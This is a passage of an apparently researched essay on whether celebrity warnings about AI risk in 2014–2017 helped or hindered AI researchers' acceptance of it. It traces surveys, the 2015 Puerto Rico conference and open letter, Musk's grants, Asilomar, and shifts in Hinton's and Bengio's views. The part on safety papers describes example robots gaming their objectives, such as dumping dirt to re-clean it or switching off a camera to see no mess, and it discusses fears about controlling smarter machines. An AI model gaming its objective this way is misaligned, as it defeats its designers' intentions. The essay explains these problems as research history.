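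Four of the 17 said something like this. Their examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, who seemed too confident that AI would end in disaster, and PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. Evan Hubinger criticized Conjecture, an AI start-up, for opposing sensible policies because they did not go far enough. Two interviewees thought jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, made the movement sound like a cult. The examples did not include Musk, Hawking or Bill Gates.

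McLean did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism. Everyone he interviewed was at least partly convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They could report how they thought others had reacted, but none of them was a researcher whom the warnings had driven away for good. By 2023, the public argument had moved on from Musk and Hawking, so interviewees asked about mistakes may have thought of more recent ones.

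Still, their answers are a problem for the case against celebrities. Yudkowsky was writing about AI risk long before Musk took it up, and he would have continued without him. Without celebrity warnings, the field would still have had strange and very confident advocates, and reporters would have had nobody more famous to quote instead.

### An experiment with four authors

Field's survey included an experiment that comes close to testing the messenger effect on AI experts. Each participant rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short, randomly assigned text, and then rated the statements again. One text was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Another came from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by the well-known computer scientist Bill Joy that is mainly about dangerous technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account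 of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. For comparison, the remaining participants read a Wired article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

Participants found Russell's text slightly more convincing than the others. Overall, they became a little more concerned about AI risk after reading, but that change and the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance.

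An eminent professor moved people hardly more than a magazine article did, but this is only weak evidence against a large messenger effect because the experiment was small. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text if the groups were equal. Before the reading, answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, the average answers of two groups of 22 would have to differ by about 0.7 points for a simple comparison to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after would lower that threshold somewhat. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a point, which would matter a good deal across a whole profession.

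The texts also differed in much more than their authors, so if readers preferred Russell's, they may have been responding to his reputation, his restraint or his reasoning. None of the four authors was a celebrity from outside the field, so the experiment could not show whether Musk's name would have done worse than no name.

One participant's comment shows how hard it is to separate the speaker from the argument. The participant was suspicious of a forecast based on growing computing power because it resembled those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and also explained that Kurzweil's reasoning was flawed because a chip with as many transistors as a brain has neurons will not necessarily be as intelligent as a person. Researchers who groaned at Musk's name often had a substantive objection too.

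### What researchers would have thought anyway

The public backlash makes researchers seem more annoyed by the celebrities than they were, because reporters went looking for it. A journalist with an alarming quote from Musk needs somebody to disagree with him, and a researcher who thinks the matter is complicated is less useful for that. The articles are therefore weak evidence of what most researchers felt. But without Musk, nobody would have telephoned Ng or Brooks for a rebuttal, and some senior people would never have taken a position in print.

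Many researchers also had objections that did not depend on who was speaking. In 2022 Vael Gates put the argument about faulty objectives to researchers with no celebrity involved, and they were still split over whether it was valid. Some expected engineers to solve the problem during their normal work or catch it in testing. Others said that people have conflicting goals too, or that machines do not need to match human wishes perfectly. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI. Russell's credentials did not prevent criticism either. In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a Physics Today reviewer admired the writing in Russell's *Human Compatible* but complained that too many people were writing about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice was more pressing.

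A defender of the case could reply that these disagreements were too small to explain so much hostility. Russell ends his chapter on the debate with Alexander's joke that skeptics and believers say the same two things in opposite order: that a couple of bright people should start on the early parts of the problem, and that nobody should panic or ban AI research. If the two sides were that close, the anger must have come from somewhere else, and Musk's talk of demons is an obvious candidate.

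The joke fairly describes Etzioni and Russell in their milder moments, but it leaves out how important each side thought the work was. Most researchers in the 2016 survey thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, while Russell thought it might decide the future of humanity. People can disagree angrily about that even when no billionaire is involved.

The hardest part of this case to establish is that a quieter campaign would have done better. David Krueger, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, thought people in AI safety were too afraid of sensational language. He said phrases such as "AI might take over" get attention and state the concern clearly. Russell had already tried the quiet approach when his textbook raised the question in 1994, and very few researchers did anything about it for the next twenty years.

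## The case that the warnings helped

Those twenty quiet years are also the best argument that the warnings helped. Russell, Horvitz and a few others had raised the subject politely inside the field, and hardly anyone took it up. Yet by January 2017, less than two and a half years after Musk's first tweet about AI risk, the subject had an open letter with thousands of signatures, research grants and a technical agenda from researchers at Google and OpenAI. On this view, famous people made AI risk too prominent for researchers to ignore, and Musk then paid some of them to work on it.

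### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part. Russell, Norvig, Horvitz and DeepMind's three founders were on the organizing committee. The program, published in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had sessions on the economy, on the law, on how and when people might build human-level AI, and on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The speakers on the intelligence explosion included Musk, Bostrom and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had co-chaired the AAAI's 2008–09 panel. Ng, Etzioni, Brooks and LeCun appear in neither the program nor the caption of the group photograph, so the meeting probably drew mostly people who were already willing to discuss the subject.

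The organizers let in no journalists and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, did not announce the conference until it was over. Participants could not repeat what anyone had said without that person's permission. Apart from Musk's presence, this was the sort of quiet academic meeting that critics of the celebrities would have preferred.

The open letter that came out of the conference is equally mild. It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which Russell and colleagues explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. Both of those topics come up only in the longer, attached list of research priorities, after pages on jobs, privacy and software bugs.

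In that list, Russell and colleagues illustrated faulty objectives with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can do best by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. They argued for long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth a modest sum even if the house will probably never burn down. They also cited Etzioni's 1994 paper with Daniel Weld, which warned that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe".

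More than 8,000 people had signed the letter by the end of 2015. They included Hinton, Bengio, Etzioni, the AAAI's president, Dietterich, and several of its former presidents, including Horvitz. The AAAI printed the letter in its magazine, with a note that many AAAI fellows had signed.

The letter was easy to sign, because even someone who thought talk of extinction was absurd could want AI systems to do what people want. Etzioni signed it and spent the next three years arguing against worry about superintelligence. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many researchers accepted AI risk. They may have mattered more as protection for researchers who wanted to work on the subject. A graduate student, for example, could now point out that the president of the AAAI had called for such research.

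### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and adding that he agreed with them. The institute's later press release, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), also credits the researchers' agreement with moving him to give. If so, the academics had already lent Musk credibility when he funded them. But both statements came from the institute, which had good reason to present the gift this way, and Musk had been worried for months before anyone signed the open letter.

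Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants worth about $7 million. At most $6 million of this came from Musk, and $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research center led by Bostrom. Four smaller grants paid for conferences and teaching. The other 32 funded research projects, and the median size of these was about $130,000. The table gives some examples.

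| Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning machines' values with people's | $342,727 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when AI systems fail | $255,160 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting situations a system was not designed for | $200,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
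| Daniel Weld, University of Washington | Ethics for programs that make plans | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, University of Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Conference on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |

Only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence". Most of the university researchers planned to study problems that their colleagues would have recognized as ordinary computer science, law or economics.

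Dietterich gives the strongest support to the view that the warnings helped, because he welcomed their effects without believing the most dramatic of them. In a statement from Oregon State University about Musk's gift, he said that the risks of AI were getting "some long-overdue attention" after years of discussion in a few small academic circles, and he called this attention and the funding "a very important step". He also said that machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate people was more science fiction than scientific fact. Vardi took a grant too and was still criticizing talk of superintelligence in Phoenix the following year, so the money could evidently get researchers to take part without changing their minds about extinction.

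### A cleaning robot instead of a demon

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) gave practitioners a way to approach the subject without assuming superintelligence. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper discussed "accidents", meaning harmful behavior that a machine's designers did not intend, and used an office-cleaning robot as an example.

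Accidents can happen because the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or switch off its camera if it earns points for seeing no mess. In other cases, the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones, and nobody wants to answer a question about each item. Even with a perfect objective, learning can go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, or follow habits on a factory floor that were safe only in an office.

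The paper then discusses possible solutions. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but cannot list everything else the robot might break. A more general solution is to penalize the robot for any change to the room since the start. This fails because the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also do harm, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers could test ideas like these on the systems they already had.

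The vase example illustrates the same argument as Russell's example of the pedestrians, but Amodei and colleagues wanted to separate that argument from the public debate. They wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

The approach lasted. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the paper a landmark, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its categories. The paper's success fits both views of the celebrities' warnings. Its authors plainly regarded alarming accounts of the subject as a handicap, as the celebrities' critics would expect, but the alarm may also have helped create an audience for a calmer account. The authors attributed the growing attention to rapid progress in AI and did not mention Musk.

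The paper had some connection with his grants. Two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico and received small grants, Christiano for research and Steinhardt for a summer program. Dario Amodei had helped review the applications. This doesn't show that the grants led to the paper, since people with these interests could have met in other ways.

### Workshops, laboratories and Asilomar

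Safety also became a topic at the field's main conferences. In December 2015 a member of the institute helped organize a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 Steinhardt ran a workshop at ICML, the other leading conference, with support from the grant program. By early 2017, according to the institute, grant recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organized or taken part in 87 workshops.

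In its annual report, the institute overstates its influence in one case by listing the first workshop on AI, ethics and society, held at the AAAI's 2015 meeting in Austin, among the results of its conference, letters and grants. The meeting ended on 30 January, less than four weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, so the workshop's organizers had almost certainly begun planning it before the conference.

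Metz found that by 2018, DeepMind and OpenAI (founded in December 2015) both had research groups devoted to AI safety. Some of their staff came from the circle around the institute. Christiano had moved to OpenAI by January 2017, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the organizers of the Puerto Rico conference, had joined DeepMind.

That month the institute held a second, larger meeting at Asilomar in California. Musk was one of five sponsors. The recipients of the 2015 grants spent the first two days presenting their work to one another. According to Conn's program, LeCun gave a talk on human-level AI at the main conference and then joined a panel with Etzioni, Bengio and Hassabis. Kate Crawford, who seven months earlier had called worry about superintelligence a distraction, spoke on a panel about law.

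Another panel discussed superintelligence. When the moderator asked the nine panelists whether it was possible, each said yes until Musk, who said no. The audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it was. Three years earlier, few people would have expected the head of Facebook's AI laboratory to attend a meeting where everyone would understand this joke.

The participants also drew up 23 principles for AI, including one about designing highly autonomous systems with the right goals. According to the Future of Life Institute, at least 90 percent of participants supported each principle. The organizers had polled people on competing versions and could leave out whatever divided them, which makes the high support less impressive. Etzioni's speech in Palm Springs fourteen months later showed that attending had not converted the skeptics.

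Skeptics and believers had begun to discuss the subject at the same scientific meetings. Dafoe's 2018 remark about no longer seeming "lost in science fiction" describes this change. He worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, which had shared the largest of the 2015 grants, so he was well placed to notice it and also had a stake in it.

### Which steps depended on Musk

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, paid for the entire Puerto Rico conference, so it did not depend on Musk's money. The institute spent only about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, most of it on this one. The conference did not depend on publicity either, and the organizers took care to avoid it. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point for serious academic attention to AI risk, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. If he was right,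 the turning point was a private meeting organized largely by academics and funded by someone most newspaper readers had never heard of.

Academics might well have written the open letter anyway. Horvitz and Selman's panel had already recommended more research in 2009, and Russell and his colleagues presented their priorities as a continuation of that work. But the panel's recommendation had produced little in more than five years, while the letter collected thousands of signatures within months. Musk's and Hawking's signatures must have helped it reach the news. Their influence on the leading researchers is less clear, since many of those researchers had signed by the time Musk announced his gift.

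Partly because of the letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, contacted Russell. He then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy, which gave this account, was not sure whether the grant program had also played a part. LeCun, who thought Musk's fears were exaggerated, found funding elsewhere. In 2015, the Sloan Foundation gave his university $100,000 towards a symposium on the future of AI research and its impact on society (Sloan Foundation, 2015).

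Of these steps, the grants depended most clearly on Musk, and the 2015 competition would probably not have taken place without him. He was the grant program's only donor besides Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, it described the program as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety.

The competition's effect is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy published a review about 18 months after the projects began. Daniel Dewey, a program officer there, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and probably would not have happened without the program. But eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Those people would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway, and the same was true of at least some of the six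 policy projects. The review also lists "increasing the perceived legitimacy" of safety research as a benefit of uncertain size.

Dewey had low confidence in these judgments and was not neutral, since he had helped run the competition, but the review is fairly critical. Many projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants would describe research they were already doing as safety research. Deep learning researchers were among the people who mattered most to the program's purpose, but Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2015 that they were underrepresented among the winners, perhaps because some strong applicants from leading universities had withdrawn when they learned how small the grants would be.

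In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years for a new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. That is about $1.1 million a year, roughly ten times what his 2015 grant provided if he spread it over three years. Academic safety research would therefore probably have started without Musk, but a year or two later. His program may still have made Open Philanthropy's gift easier. Selman and Michael Wellman, two of the professors who joined Russell's center, had also won grants in 2015, and the 300 applications would have shown a donor that there were people to fund.

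### Useful money, unhelpful headlines

An anonymous donor could have paid for the same 37 projects, so what the money achieved is not a messenger effect, and it is compatible with the view that Musk's fame did harm. His gift paid for Dietterich's research, but it also led to headlines such as Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015). Skynet is the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Even the Oxford school that housed Bostrom's institute ran a news item on its website titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. When the Future of Life Institute announced the grants, in the week that a new Terminator film opened, Max Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

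The help and the harm also reached different people, since grants affected the few hundred researchers who applied for them, while headlines reached everyone in the field. Suppose 10,000 people work in AI, headlines about Skynet make 500 of them more dismissive, and grants lead 50 others to start research on safety. Average opinion of safety research would fall, although many more people would be working on it. The warnings would therefore seem harmful if judged by what a typical researcher thought, but helpful if judged by the number of papers and workshops.

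Musk's fame may still have helped in ways that his money alone could not. Dietterich welcomed the attention as well as the funding, and a competition from an unknown donor might have attracted fewer than 300 applicants. Musk's name could also have kept some people away. A survey of applicants and of researchers who decided against applying could have shown which effect was larger, but nobody seems to have done one.

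## The case that the messengers mattered little

Researchers may not have cared very much who gave the warnings. If so, most of them would have dismissed AI risk in 2015 no matter who had raised it, and those who later changed their minds did so because AI had become far more capable. The argument makes three claims:

1. Critics rejected the warnings mainly because the AI of the time looked weak.
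2. Ordinary researchers already disagreed with one another about AI risk, and their opinions moved slowly.
3. Large changes of mind followed jumps in what AI could do.

### Weak machines

Popular Science published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) within days of Gates's remarks on Reddit. The writer asked how anyone builds a prison for a demon "when demons aren't real". The researchers were calmer. The writer found that the "common thread" in their answers was time, since they did not expect superintelligence to sneak up on them. LeCun defended Musk a little, calling his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted".

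The writer also asked Vicarious, an AI start-up, what it was doing about superintelligence, and it was doing nothing. Musk had invested in the company to keep an eye on the field, and he had praised the leading AI companies for taking "great steps to ensure safety", but having him as an investor had evidently not made the danger seem any closer.

Etzioni gave The New Yorker a similar explanation of the dispute for its 2015 profile of Bostrom. He said that many of the disagreements "come down to what time scale you are thinking about". Nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, he said, but most computer scientists saw no reason it should not happen in a million.

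Researchers had reacted in much the same way before any celebrity was involved. Bart Selman, who helped organize the AAAI's 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Some panelists worried about stirring up unfounded alarm. The people they found too excitable were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to move beyond human limits, and hardly any of them were famous.

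Both before and after Musk spoke, researchers objected that superintelligence was far off, which suggests that he did not cause the objection. But Brooks and Calo also complained about the warners' credentials, and a reporter who asks about superintelligence will naturally be told how far away it is.

### Gradual change before ChatGPT

Ordinary researchers were divided about Russell's problem in 2016, but their opinions shifted before ChatGPT came out. In surveys by Grace and her colleagues, support for AI safety research rose between 2016 and 2022 and then leveled off, while forecasts of human-level AI hardly moved until after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT therefore changed when the typical researcher expected human-level AI much more than it changed their level of concern.

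Some prominent researchers may also have changed their views early. V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, grouped Bengio with LeCun and Ng as public skeptics. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, replied that all three had "moved on this issue", which he had discussed with Bengio several times. He also saw "tremendous progress" in machine-learning researchers' attitudes in general. About six years later, another reader asked whether this had continued, and Krueger said it had, perhaps slightly faster than he had expected. He said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and a growing appreciation of AI's other effects on society had "helped change people's views somewhat".

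Krueger was well placed to judge Bengio's opinion but less so Ng's, and Ng's public statements changed little. If Krueger was right about the field, its attitude was improving while most people in it still thought AI was weak. Those months also included the Puerto Rico conference, the open letter, Musk's grants and conversations like Krueger's with his supervisor, and any of these could have helped. The slow change before 2022 is therefore the hardest part of this history to explain by technology alone.

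### Geoffrey Hinton

In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. Talking with Bostrom at the Royal Society in London, in front of a reporter from The New Yorker, Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He feared that governments would use it to terrorize people, but admitted he kept working on it because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, Hinton said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, except that a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond.

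Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, dates his change of mind to the previous year. Until then, he had thought language models were powerful but handled language less well than people do. When Google and OpenAI built systems that used much more data, he began to think that what went on inside them might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

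Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, asked Hinton what had changed. He answered that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "that shocked me". For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building. He now thought digital machines had an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a system can share whatever one of them learns, while people pass on knowledge slowly. According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he expected AI to become smarter than people in perhaps five to 20 years. That was at least 27 years sooner than he had told Bostrom.

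Hinton also told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", but he had plainly thought about it. He gave Lazarus the same example of the mother and baby that he had given eight years earlier, so his opinion about control had hardly changed. But he now expected the problem to arise sooner. He had met Bostrom, the argument's best-known advocate, face to face in 2015, but came to see the matter as urgent only because of a language model.

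Neither Metz's article nor Lazarus's mentions Musk, Hawking or Bill Gates. This is only weak evidence that the three had no influence, because neither writer seems to have asked about them. Still, it would be surprising if a man who had spent half a century in the field had put off taking the warnings seriously because of who was giving them.

Hinton's job at Google affected when he spoke. He signed neither of the open letters about AI that circulated in spring 2023, and he told Metz that he had not wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. He told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organization censors himself to some extent. Several of the critics of 2015–2017 also worked for companies investing heavily in AI, so their public statements may not have closely matched their private opinions either.

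### Yoshua Bengio

Readers can check Bengio's later account against his public statements from the time. According to University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), he said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and added, "But ask me again in 10 years."

Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked Bengio whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", as Musk had put it. Bengio said that progress came from years of small steps, that machines improved themselves only slowly and in specialized ways, and that they were "still so stupid". He thought people were connecting impressive demonstrations with the science fiction they had seen, but he did not criticize Musk. He also answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI.

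In the same interview, Bengio said he would consider a machine to understand language when people could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it and get a reasonable answer. "We are still far from that," he said.

He did not worry much about extinction, even after progress that had surprised him. In an interview for Ford (2018), *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that he and his colleagues had not expected the advances he listed from about 2010 to 2016 in speech recognition, computer vision, translation and the game of Go. He still refused to guess when human-level AI would arrive, except to say that it would not be in the next few years.

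Russell then tried to persuade Bengio with the technical argument. Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he understood "intellectually" the danger of a mismatch between human intentions and a machine's behavior, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Human-level AI still seemed to him decades or centuries away. He also thought it would be hard to design safety measures for it, since it would probably work very differently from existing systems.

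Bengio's response to Russell's book is probably the best evidence that the messenger was not the main obstacle. Russell was an eminent colleague who made the argument carefully and without talk of demons. Bengio read a draft closely enough to evaluate it, and it made him more aware of the risk but did not change his work.

ChatGPT changed Bengio's mind, though not at once. He first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language and seemed to reason. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned better still. Bengio thought its makers had probably just used more computing power and more or better training, whereas he had expected such progress to need new ideas, some of which he was working on himself. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and signed the letter calling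 for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

People's accounts of why they changed their minds are often unreliable, but Bengio had described the test seven years in advance. He told Knight that a machine would have to answer questions about a paragraph, and ChatGPT could do so in roughly the way he described. His worry grew soon after ChatGPT met that standard, and this timing supports the technological explanation better than any recollection could.

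Technology was still only part of the reason for Bengio's concern. A chatbot that answers questions well shows that machines are becoming capable, but not that a more capable one would be hard to control. Bengio got the argument about control from Russell's book and from further reading. At the end of the essay he thanks Krueger, among others, who had raised the subject with him years earlier. The essay does not mention Musk, Hawking or Bill Gates. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, Bengio wrote that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. That would date his interest to around the time of Bostrom's book and the celebrity warnings, although he does not mention either as a cause.

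Bengio also offers an explanation for resistance to the warnings that has little to do with who gave them. Researchers want to believe that their work is good for humanity, he writes, and it is "painful to face the idea" that it could be greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He says he had been "somehow looking the other way" himself. TIME reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral" and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

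If Bengio is right, a researcher could have resisted the idea of AI risk just as strongly after hearing about it from a trusted friend. But his diagnosis also casts doubt on the critics' stated reasons. When they objected that current machines were weak, they may have found the thought comforting as well as honestly believing the objection, and the two motives are hard to tell apart while machines really are weak. Bengio expects that biases affect his own thinking too, and he criticizes certainty about doom as well as ridicule of other people's fears as science fiction.

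### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the nearest thing to a repeat of the 2014 warnings with different messengers. Its one-sentence statement began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributed the warning to "Top AI Scientists" in its headline and named Hinton and Bengio before any company executive. Russell and Norvig signed the statement, as did Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning with Bengio, and Andrew Barto, who co-wrote the one on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton.

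More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). LeCun, who had shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, had not signed it.

The open letter of 2015 avoided the word "extinction", so it is striking that senior researchers later signed a sentence built around it. But by the time the messengers changed, AI systems had also become much more capable, and the new statement did not mention demons or Terminators. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many of these people would have signed the same sentence in 2015 if Hinton had asked them.

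Critics of the statement could no longer object that its supporters did not work in AI, and some objected instead that they did. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) described a "swarm of stinging backlash" and pointed out that signers such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Hassabis were developing the kind of products they warned about. The critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* suspected hype and preferred to discuss present harms, including exploited workers, stolen data and the resources AI consumes.

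This suggests that when a messenger is better qualified, critics often object to the messenger on different grounds but keep their conclusion. The evidence would be stronger if the same people had made both complaints, but many who objected in 2023 had played no part in the dispute of 2015–2017. The signers were also an imperfect test, because critics would have had much less reason to suspect a commercial motive if every signer had been a university professor.

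Credentials did affect how much journalists listened. In its report on Hinton's resignation, the Associated Press (2023) noted that Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger had all warned about AI, but that the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention". The statement's organizers thought that researchers needed encouragement. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), acknowledges that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. If some signers kept quiet until Hinton and Bengio spoke, the messenger affected what they said in public, regardless of what they had believed in private.

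### The critics since 2018

Ng has changed his mind least. In early January 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "a term of hype" and proposed a new version of the Turing test to check claims that someone had built it. A column of 1 March 2026, reproduced in QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), reported that he still expected AGI to take decades. He thought the industry's next phase would be about systems that automate workflows. His objection in March was recognizably the one he had made with his joke about Mars, though it predates developments such as that year's wave of AI proofs in mathematics.

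LeCun and Hinton still disagreed in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarizes a discussion in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 percent and disagreed with LeCun's more optimistic view. LeCun's public remarks became more dismissive as the messengers became more qualified. In January 2015, when the best-known voices were Musk and Hawking, he partly defended Musk and signed the open letter. By the time his two closest scientific peers were giving the warnings, he was calling such fears preposterous. If his main objection had been that the messengers were unqualified, he should have become more receptive.

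Etzioni set conditions for changing his mind. In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, he agreed with Ng that it was too soon to worry, and he thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old. He also listed "canaries" that would warn of human-level AI, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test. He expected people to have ample time to design off-switches after one of these signs appeared. Three years later, Bengio judged that the best systems were "essentially passing the Turing test", at least statistically, so by his reckoning one of the signs had already appeared. Etzioni wrote the article before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show how he reacted to ChatGPT.

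On 1 January 2018, Brooks posted a list of dated predictions on his blog, including that no robot would seem as intelligent and faithful as a dog before 2048. He was still reviewing the list in January 2025 and was still skeptical of AI hype.

Zuckerberg moved furthest on timing. In 2016 he said that people were nowhere near understanding how intelligence works, and no leader of Meta, as Facebook is now called, had signed the extinction statement when the press release went out. But in July 2025 he wrote in an open letter that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. He remained an optimist, and Meta was spending heavily to build superintelligence. His case shows that someone can come to expect superintelligence soon without agreeing that it calls for the kind of alarm Musk wanted.

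Ng and LeCun still disagree with Hinton and Bengio, although the warnings now come from different people and AI systems have changed. Irritation with celebrities was therefore probably not Ng and LeCun's main reason for disagreeing. The continued split is also evidence against the idea that AI's capabilities settle the question, because all four men saw the same language models. Ng does not think such systems are close to general intelligence, and LeCun has long expected competent engineers to build in safeguards. Money, pride or the discomfort Bengio describes may also play a part, but nobody can measure those from outside.

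Others in the field shared their doubts about timing. Fortune (2025) reported in March that many researchers saw predictions of imminent AGI by the heads of AI companies as marketing. This suspicion extended to executives with technical backgrounds, including Dario Amodei, who had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that skepticism about human-level AI may have been the cautious position ten or even five years earlier, when there was little hard evidence, but is no longer obviously so. This is a reasonable defense of what the critics believed in 2015, though it also counts against anyone who has not reconsidered since.

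### A reporter who changed his mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended an effective altruism conference and wrote a critical article about its focus on AI. He has since left journalism and works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. In April 2026 he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

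Matthews was well placed to judge whether the messenger mattered, since Musk, Bostrom and Russell sat on the same panel at that conference. He remembers Musk as "strange" but does not blame him for the mistake. At the time, he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism and needed many leaps of imagination. He also noticed that only a small community took the danger seriously, and reasoned that a real threat would have mainstream computer scientists "putting out big joint statements".

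Thousands of people had signed the open letter some months earlier, but it was milder than the warning he had in mind. His reasoning suggests that the messengers did matter to him. In 2015 he wanted to hear from a large number of ordinary experts, and no celebrity could make up for their absence. He later changed his mind about how important AI would be, because the technology progressed and some people in the community he had doubted made accurate forecasts. He does not claim to have adopted any particular estimate of the danger.

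Matthews was never an AI researcher, and his current employer has a stake in the subject, so his essay cannot show what motivated practitioners. It does show that someone could dismiss AI risk with Musk in the room for reasons that had very little to do with him.

### Two converts and four years

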